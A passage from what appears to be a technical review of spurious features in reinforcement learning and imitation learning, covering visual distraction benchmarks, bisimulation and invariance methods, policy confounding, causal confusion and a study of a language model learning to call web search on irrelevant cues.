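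The tests covered Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and QT-Opt, an algorithm that estimates the value of actions and searches for the best one. Some versions also used data augmentation, which alters training images in ways that should not change which action is right. One form, RAD, crops each image at random, and another, DrQ, averages over two random crops.

When agents trained without distractions, new backgrounds caused the most damage. The best methods lost half their score when a new video made up less than 10% of the blended background. Colours had to change by up to 0.6 per channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to do the same damage. Training with background videos helped considerably, and scores on unseen videos rose with the number of training videos before levelling off.

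The main benchmark combines all three distractions. The easy version uses four background videos and a strength of 0.1 for the colour and camera changes, while the medium version uses eight videos and a strength of 0.2. The table gives average scores over the six tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Method | No distractions | Easy, static | Easy, dynamic | Medium, static | Medium, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
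| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
| SAC with RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| QT-Opt with RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |

Distractions did more damage together than their separate effects suggest. In the medium dynamic setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 52% of its score with camera changes alone, 91% with colour changes alone and 83% with background videos alone. With all three it kept 13%, though it would have kept 39% if the effects were independent. The methods tested barely beat an agent whose camera faced away from the scene.

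These agents faced the same kinds of distraction in training and evaluation, so their low scores mainly show that they failed to learn the tasks. The scores do not measure a generalisation gap. A method can score higher on this benchmark by learning faster from cluttered images, without becoming more robust to change.

### Grouping observations by future reward

Bisimulation is one way to decide which parts of an image matter. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward for every action and lead to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. Amy Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) turned this definition into a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*.

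DBC compares pairs of observations i and j. It trains an encoder to produce representations z_i and z_j by minimising

(‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P_i, P_j))²,

where r_i and r_j are the rewards, P_i and P_j are the predicted distributions of the next representations, and W₂ is a distance between distributions. If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.4, γ is 0.99 and the predicted distributions are a distance of 1 apart, the two representations should be 0.5 + 0.99 = 1.49 apart. If two images show the same robot pose in front of different walls, the target distance is zero, so the encoder learns to ignore the wall.

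This works for irrelevant backgrounds but can fail for backgrounds that correlate with reward. Suppose that in training the wall is blue whenever the pole is upright and red otherwise. An encoder could use the wall's colour to separate high-reward observations from low-reward ones, and nothing in training would favour using the pole instead. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues use the earlier result about the causal ancestors of the reward to argue that an exact bisimulation representation is robust to spurious correlations. But an exact bisimulation compares all states, including an upright pole in front of a red wall, while the algorithm learns only from the states in its training data.

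The guarantee on values is also loose. If the representation merges states within a distance ε, the optimal value changes by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)), where c is the weight that the exact bisimulation distance gives to future differences. With γ and c both at 0.99, the bound is 20,000ε.

In experiments with ten seeds, an image-reconstruction method generally did best on plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than its competitors when natural videos played in the background. A DBC agent trained in front of moving coloured circles also transferred to natural videos.

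The evidence from a driving simulator is more mixed. DBC agents drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for ordinary SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method. However, DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and the comparison used only three seeds.

DBC also depends on informative rewards. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) discusses tasks where rewards are mostly zero or constant. If every reward in the training data is zero, an encoder that maps all images to the same point has zero loss, even though it discards everything the agent needs.

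*Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning with the Reward Sequence Distribution* (2023) instead builds a representation from the distribution of future reward sequences. Its agents were trained with one, two or three sets of moving backgrounds and tested on 30 unseen ones. One version of the method improved performance by an average of 6.5% over six tasks. A background that predicted reward in training would also help predict reward sequences, so this method shares DBC's weakness when a correlation holds throughout the training data.

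### VIBR: similar errors across views

Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023), in *VIBR*, applied V-REx directly to the critic. VIBR stands for View-Invariant Bellman Residuals. During training, the simulator produces several images, or views, of every state. Let o_k be view k of the current state and o′_l be view l of the next one. For each pair of views, the loss is

L(k, l) = E[(Q(o_k, a) − r − γ Q(o′_l, a′))²],

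where Q is the critic's estimate of return and a′ is the next action. The estimate from one view should therefore agree with the reward plus the discounted estimate from the other view one step later. The full objective is

mean of L(k, l) + β Var(L(k, l)).

The main experiments used two views, one without distractions and one with moderate distractions, which gives four losses. The variance term is the V-REx penalty, with pairs of views in place of environments.

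Using views of the same state avoids several problems that V-REx has elsewhere. Every pair shares the same states, actions and rewards, so covariate shift, unequal reward noise and differences in the best achievable return cannot make the four losses unequal. The losses can still differ if one view shows the state less clearly, which is a form of unequal sensor noise. As with ordinary V-REx, a strong penalty can reverse the gradient of the lowest loss, although Dupuis and colleagues say the penalty only reduces that loss's weight.

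They argue that requiring similar predictions is less restrictive than requiring identical representations. Identical representations always give the same value estimate, but different representations can too. The network can therefore keep details that differ between views, as long as its value estimates agree.

The experiments used six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, with four seeds per task. VIBR competed with five baselines:

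- DBC.
- SPR, which predicts future representations.
- CURL, which learns to match two versions of the same image and separate them from other images.
- Feature matching, which makes the representations of two views equal.
- DrQ, which uses only data augmentation.

All the agents trained on both views. The researchers evaluated them without distractions (C0) and at four levels of difficulty. The hardest level, C4, used 50 unseen background videos, with colour and camera changes at a strength of 0.3. The distracted training view used four videos and a strength of 0.1.

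VIBR's interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) was 65% higher than DBC's across the four distracted levels. Its generalisation gap, measured as the proportion of the C0 score lost, was 54% smaller. All the methods did about equally well at C0, so faster learning of the basic task does not explain the difference. None of the baselines made statistically significant progress on C4.

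The 65% advantage reflects more than the variance penalty. With β = 0, VIBR still trained on predictions across pairs of views, and this alone greatly improved on DrQ. Minimising the largest of the four losses also worked almost as well as the full method. The penalty mostly affected early training.

Dupuis and colleagues also chose β by task, using 5 for the walker, 0.1 for the ball-in-cup task and 1 for the others. They selected the values that maximised scores and transfer, so they appear to have used evaluation results to choose them.

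VIBR and data augmentation both work by showing the agent the same state with different appearances, which weakens any link between appearance and reward. With a penalty on ordinary recorded environments, training has to identify which link is unstable, whereas augmentation requires someone to know which parts of the image can change safely. VIBR requires a simulator or several cameras during training, but only one view afterwards.

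### Recent scores with world models

In *VIGOR*, the newest large comparison, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven types of visual change, including new background colours and background videos. They used six Control Suite tasks and four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, another simulated benchmark. The arm had to open a door, assemble a nut, put a peg in a hole and lift an object.

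The table gives average returns over all tasks, changes and difficulty levels, with ten seeds.

| Method | Approach | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | Augmentation | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| SVEA | Augmentation | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| SRM | Augmentation | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SimGRL | Augmentation | 710.2 | 40.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | World model | 599.1 | 40.2 |
| DreamerV3 | World model | 635.3 | 64.3 |
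| HRSSM | World model | 663.1 | 45.1 |
| Dr. G | World model | 623.7 | 54.0 |
| VIGOR on DreamerV3 | World model with augmentation | 767.8 | 98.1 |
| VIGOR on TD-MPC2 | World model with augmentation | 777.6 | 131.8 |

The world models without VIGOR did worse than the best augmentation methods. Park and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. A changed image produces an unfamiliar representation, and the model then predicts each later representation from the faulty one before it, over several steps.

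VIGOR shifts all the training images slightly and blends half of them with unrelated pictures. It then trains the model to predict the same future representations from the blended images as from those that were only shifted. In a test on two Control Suite tasks and two Robosuite tasks, removing this requirement reduced the score to 89% of the full method's on the Control Suite and 46% on Robosuite. Removing another requirement, that the two kinds of image have similar representations, had a smaller effect, reducing the scores to 93% and 88%.

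These requirements are also a form of invariant prediction, but they apply to individual images. V-REx compares average losses, so errors on different images can cancel out. VIGOR can use the stricter comparison because it creates the altered image without changing the state.

The advantage over SRM on the Control Suite is small, at 3.4%. On Robosuite it is 43.6% by the ordinary mean but 16.2% by the interquartile mean, and the two methods' 95% confidence intervals for the interquartile mean overlap. A few tasks or conditions with large gains probably account for much of the difference. Camera rotations remained difficult for VIGOR. The scores are not comparable with those in the previous table, because Stone and colleagues included distractions in training.

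A method's ranking can change when another team runs the comparison. *Dream to Generalize* (2025), which introduced Dr. G, reports an improvement of about 65% over the best earlier method when relatively simple videos replaced the background. In the newer test, which used a wider range of changes, Dr. G scored slightly below DreamerV3 on both benchmarks.

None of the methods in the table uses a pretrained visual encoder, a network already trained on a large collection of images or videos. The evidence on whether these encoders help is mixed. According to *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), well-tuned agents that train their encoder from scratch can compete with agents that use frozen pretrained encoders. A pretrained encoder might recognise a pole in front of any wall, but it has not learned which parts of the image cause reward, so a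 policy trained on its output could still rely on the wall.

Newer benchmarks separate the visual changes more carefully. *KAGE-Bench* (2026) has 34 pairs of training and test conditions in six groups: the agent's appearance, background, distractors, effects, filters and layout. It scores each method by its best result at any point in training, to test whether the method could close a gap in principle. This estimate is optimistic, because an engineer who cannot see the test environment does not know when to stop training.

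### A background that predicts reward

None of these benchmarks makes the background predict reward in training and then removes that correlation. A wider search found no test that does this, only related ones. In the closest one with images, by Dunion and colleagues, the correlated feature was the colour of the robot's body rather than the background.

Other tests use objects or added state variables as distractors. In *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a grid had to pick up a ball of a given colour. An irrelevant red box was either beside the right ball, beside a wrong one, or absent. Policies built from decision trees did better than neural networks in all three cases.

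*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) adds state variables that follow the typical rise of reward during an episode, using a curve of the form 1 − exp(−κt) with oscillation and noise. These variables depend only on time, so they are correlated with the agent's behaviour without being affected by it. A visual version could use a sky that grows brighter as an episode progresses.

A visual version of the scaled-copy experiment would be easy to build. The Distracting Control Suite can change the background before it renders each image, so a researcher could make the background's brightness proportional to the pole's angle, with factors of 1 and 2 in training and 3 at test. Blurring the pole would encourage the agent to rely on the background. A further test could set the brightness at random, so that it no longer depends on the angle.

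The experiment could then compare pooled training, IRM, V-REx and DBC on the same images. Augmentation that randomises brightness would be a useful reference, but it would have an advantage because whoever chose it would already know which feature was spurious.

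## Spurious features that arise in ordinary training

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the unreliable feature to the agent's observations. Spurious correlations can also come from the agent's own behaviour, from the people who demonstrate a task, or from a reward that ignores part of what the agent does. IRM and V-REx can only help if the training data come from labelled environments and the correlation varies between them. The studies in this section did not train on such data, and instead used new data, interventions or changed rewards as remedies.

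### Habits that depend on a fixed route

An agent can create a spurious correlation by always behaving the same way. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding, because the policy influences both what the agent has already observed and what it observes next.

One of their examples is an agent that crosses a grid and can see both its location and a clock. Suppose the best route is five steps right and then three steps up. Once the agent always takes this route, it can tell its exact location from the clock, so "go up after five steps" works as well as "go up in the sixth column". If something then delays the agent by one step, the clock rule makes it turn one column too early. An agent that moved at random could not have used the clock this way.

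The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's representation keeps. The policy π confounds the representation if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits, while the right side covers every state that looks the same to the agent.

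The main experiment used a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can remember the signal, but if it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can choose the right goal from its location alone. At test time, the researchers added ice that made agents slip from one path to the other. During PPO training, the agents' test return first rose, then fell as they settled on fixed routes. To check the cause, the researchers swapped the signal in the agent's input and measured how much its action probabilities changed. Near the goal, swapping the signal changed these probabilities early in training but eventually had no effect.

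More varied data helped. DQN kept performing optimally on the ice with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps, but its return fell with a buffer of 10,000. Keeping 10% random exploration prevented this drop with the smaller buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze but not in a second task. All the tasks were small grids, and the results are averages over ten seeds.

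### How the advantage function weakens the habit

Suau (2025) argues in *Breaking Habits* that using the advantage in policy-gradient training, which is already common, counteracts policy confounding. Policy-gradient methods make sampled actions more or less likely according to a weight. This weight can be Q, the expected return after taking the action, or the advantage, which is Q minus V, the expected return before the action is chosen. Researchers normally use the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy.

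The example is a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 6, a key at the beginning and a door at the end. The agent starts at cell 2 in training, so by the time it reaches cell 6 it usually has the key. At test time it starts at cell 6 without the key. An agent that has learned to move right whenever it is at cell 6 reaches the door and earns nothing.

If the representation keeps only the location, the advantage is

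A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] · [Q(s, a) − Q̃].

Here P is the share of visits to that location with this state and action, and Q̃ is the average value of the other state-action pairs there. A very common pair therefore gets a small weight. The table gives Suau's values for moving right at cell 6. Q is always 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key at cell 6 | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
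|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If the weight is Q, every routine success reinforces moving right at full strength, while a failure without the key has zero weight, so the agent learns nothing from it. If the weight is the advantage, routine successes soon have almost no effect, while a rare failure has a large effect.

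In this corridor and two other grid tasks, PPO agents trained on advantages did well both in training and when forced off their usual route. Agents trained on Q did poorly off the route. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. Using advantages or Q gives the same update when averaged over unlimited data, so the benefit of advantages depends on batches being small enough to miss rare states. Larger batches improved the Q-trained agents in two of the three tasks.

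The earlier PPO agents had failed even though PPO normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most implementations rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size. If a batch contains only routine successes, rescaling makes their tiny advantages large. Switching the rescaling on did make agents fail when they were off their usual route.

The experiments leave some doubt about the mechanism, because the benefit may come partly from more varied data. In the maze with the coloured signal, agents trained on advantages kept using several routes, while the others settled on one route per signal. The formula also assumes that estimates of Q reflect the full state. They do when they come from the returns of complete attempts, but the formula no longer holds if a network with the same reduced representation estimates Q. Suau tested only three simple tasks, all designed to produce policy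 confounding, and does not claim that an agent is guaranteed to learn the true causes.

These studies trained in one environment, but data from different policies could serve as several. In the table, the average reward for moving right at cell 6, given only the location, is 0.832 under the random policy and 0.999 under the best one. Given the location and the key, it is the same under both. Data labelled with the policy that collected them would therefore vary in the way that IRM and V-REx require. Neither paper tried this. DQN's large buffer mixed such data without labels, and pooled training was enough there because the remembered signal or key predicts reward better than location alone.

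### Games and goal misgeneralisation

Several earlier results fit the same pattern. Suau and colleagues cite Machado and colleagues (2018) on Atari games, which in the original benchmark always started the same way and responded identically to the same actions. A policy could score well by memorising a sequence of actions without reacting to the screen. The timer in Song and colleagues' Sonic experiments works like the clock in the grid. Lan and colleagues (2023) found that well-trained agents controlling simulated bodies often failed when started from states their own policies would not normally reach.

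In goal misgeneralisation, the correlation comes from the training levels instead of the agent's route. In the best-known case, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, where the agent earns reward for collecting a coin, and always placed the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end.

Labelling the CoinRun training levels by group would not have helped, because running to the end earned the reward in all of them. A policy that did so was optimal in every possible group, so neither IRM nor V-REx would have rejected it. The training data has to include levels where the coin is elsewhere, and regret-based training searches for such levels.

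### Causal confusion in imitation learning

An agent that learns by imitation can also mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the camera shows the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light is on. This predicts the driver's actions well, but the light comes on only after someone brakes. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to rely on the view of the road, and drives better.

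Past actions cause the same problem. Suppose a driver's action is the same as a moment earlier in 95% of frames. A network that copies the previous action is then 95% accurate on the recordings, but if it controls a car that starts at rest, the car never moves. So although memory could help an agent infer a scale factor, it can make an imitator worse by giving it access to its previous actions.

The clearest evidence comes from driving experiments by Wang and colleagues (2019) in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. The experiments compared two networks with the same architecture, only one of which received the car's recent path. Lower perplexity means lower prediction error on held-out demonstrations.

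| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with history predicted the expert's actions on held-out data more accurately than the network without history. However, it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, so held-out accuracy would have been a poor way to choose between them.

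De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simpler tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. The tasks were MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), a one-legged hopping robot and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The comparison agents saw random noise in place of the previous action in the first two tasks, and the unaltered game images in the other three. Agents that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the comparison agents or never matched them.

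Their remedy is to test which inputs the policy should use:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding a random subset of the n input variables each time. The network also receives the list of visible variables, so it learns a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets.
2. Choose a subset, let its policy act for one episode and record the return.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the return from which variables were visible, and use it to choose more promising subsets.
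4. Repeat, then keep the subset that the model favours most.

A second version asks the expert what to do in states where the policies disagree most, so it needs no returns.

When it used returns, the method found the correct variables in MountainCar and the hopping task within tens of episodes. GAIL, the imitation method that Jabri and colleagues built on, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on the hopping task. In the Atari games, the researchers compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The method improved returns in all three games, and in Pong and UpNDown it matched an agent that used the same compression but never saw the previous action. Asking the expert did not help in the Atari games.

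The method needs inputs that separate causes from other variables. When the researchers mixed the three MountainCar inputs by a random rotation, the return fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. They tested the method only on tasks where they had added the misleading variable themselves, not on the driving task that motivated it.

These demonstrations were not divided into labelled environments in which the link between successive actions varied. Recordings from several drivers might provide such environments if some drivers changed their actions more often than others, and one could then apply an invariance penalty to the imitation loss. Letting the imitator act in the task breaks the link more directly, because the previous action then comes from the imitator instead of the expert. However, this means letting flawed policies act, which is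 risky with a real car.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes the state in which a task starts and uses the results to decide which observations to hide, so it needs neither expert queries nor rewards. On a cart-and-pole task and a simulated reaching arm, its method performed almost as well as a policy from which researchers had removed the confusing inputs by hand. The method may hide more observations than necessary, but varying the start states reduces this.

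Causal confusion can also affect the learned reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a model learned a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories. The model rewarded the wrong features even when trained on many comparisons. A policy that optimises such a reward perfectly would still do the wrong thing, so an invariance penalty on the policy alone would not correct the error.

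### Background colour in robot demonstrations

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports a test with a real robot arm, first published in *CUPID* (2025). The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but the researchers deliberately made each motion occur more often with a particular background colour. People could easily introduce such a correlation unintentionally by recording each motion on a different day.

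At test time, the background was always white, the colour that usually went with horizontal pulling. The policy succeeded in only 44% of attempts. It often pulled horizontally despite a book on top, and the book fell.

The remedy estimates how each demonstration affects the robot's success. Let τ be an attempt by the trained policy, with return R(τ) = 1 for success and −1 for failure, and let H be its length. The score of a demonstration ξ is

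Ψ(ξ) = E[ (R(τ)/H) Σ_{(s′,a′) in τ} Σ_{(s,a) in ξ} ψ((s′,a′), (s,a)) ].

The term ψ estimates how much more likely the policy would have been to take action a′ in state s′ if training had weighted the demonstrated step (s, a) slightly more. A demonstration that encouraged the actions in failed attempts therefore gets a low score. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations and trained a new policy on the rest.

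The lowest scores went mainly to horizontal pulls in front of a white background. Removing half of the demonstrations left a more balanced set, and success rose from 44% (11 of 25 attempts) to 84% (21 of 25). This difference is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.007), but the test does not account for variation between training runs.

Two methods that selected demonstrations by quality barely helped, because they tended to select the more consistent horizontal pulls. Another method searched for states that distinguish failed attempts from successful ones, and identified the book on top, instead of the background, as the cause of failure. That book was present in the failures, but the correct response to it was to pull vertically.

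The successful method needed scores from 25 attempts by the original policy, including attempts in conditions where the correlation caused failures. IRM and V-REx do not normally use this information.

Labelling the demonstrations by background colour would not have exposed the shortcut. Suppose that 80% of the pulls with a white background are horizontal and 80% of those with the other colour are vertical. A predictor that outputs these percentages makes the best possible use of colour in both groups and has the same loss in each, so both penalties are zero. Useful environments would have to differ in the strength of the correlation between colour and direction, such as recordings from two rooms where the figure is 80% in one and 95% in the other.

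### Language models that call tools on irrelevant cues

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code while answering, and it received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to every question of one type. For factual questions, the cue was a label resembling a web-index entry, a reference tag, or an instruction to put the answer between answer tags. They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured the difference in how often it searched the web. The table gives this difference in percentage points for DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems not used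 in training.

| Cue added to factual questions | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, changed reward | GSM8K, changed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reference tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The question itself shows whether it is about facts or mathematics, so the model did not need the cue, but the reward did not discourage using it. On GSM8K, the model trained with the web-index label searched on 40.1% of problems with the label and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same in both cases (83.0% and 84.4%), so checking only the answers would have missed the habit.

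When Yang and colleagues added programming-related cues to the mathematics problems, the model did not develop a similar habit of running Python on factual questions. They think this is because the model had not learned the mathematics task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. When they added the programming cues to factual questions instead, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning also seems to matter.

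The explanation is plausible, but it rests on two tasks that differ in many ways, and each run used a single random seed. A more direct test would be to train the model until it improved at mathematics, then test the programming cues again.

The changed reward subtracted 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model classified as unnecessary, so two such calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer. This almost eliminated the effect of the cues, and accuracy on the mathematics problems did not fall overall. However, the published results for this reward cover only mathematics, where searching is never needed. A model that had stopped searching entirely would have produced the same search rates, so the test should also measure how often the model still searches on factual questions.

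Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag cue accompanied factual questions. On DeepMath, the cue raised searching by 21.7 points when the pairing was perfect, by about 12 points at 80% or 90%, and by no more than about 2 points at 70% or below. Each pairing strength had its own training run. Combining data from two of these runs into one, labelled by source, would give environments like those in Colored MNIST. The paper cites IRM but does not test it.

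Even then, a penalty on differences in reward might not correct the habit of searching unnecessarily, because those searches hardly changed the share of correct answers. The penalty would have to apply to the choice of tool, and training would need some signal about which calls were necessary. The second language model provided that signal without requiring several environments.
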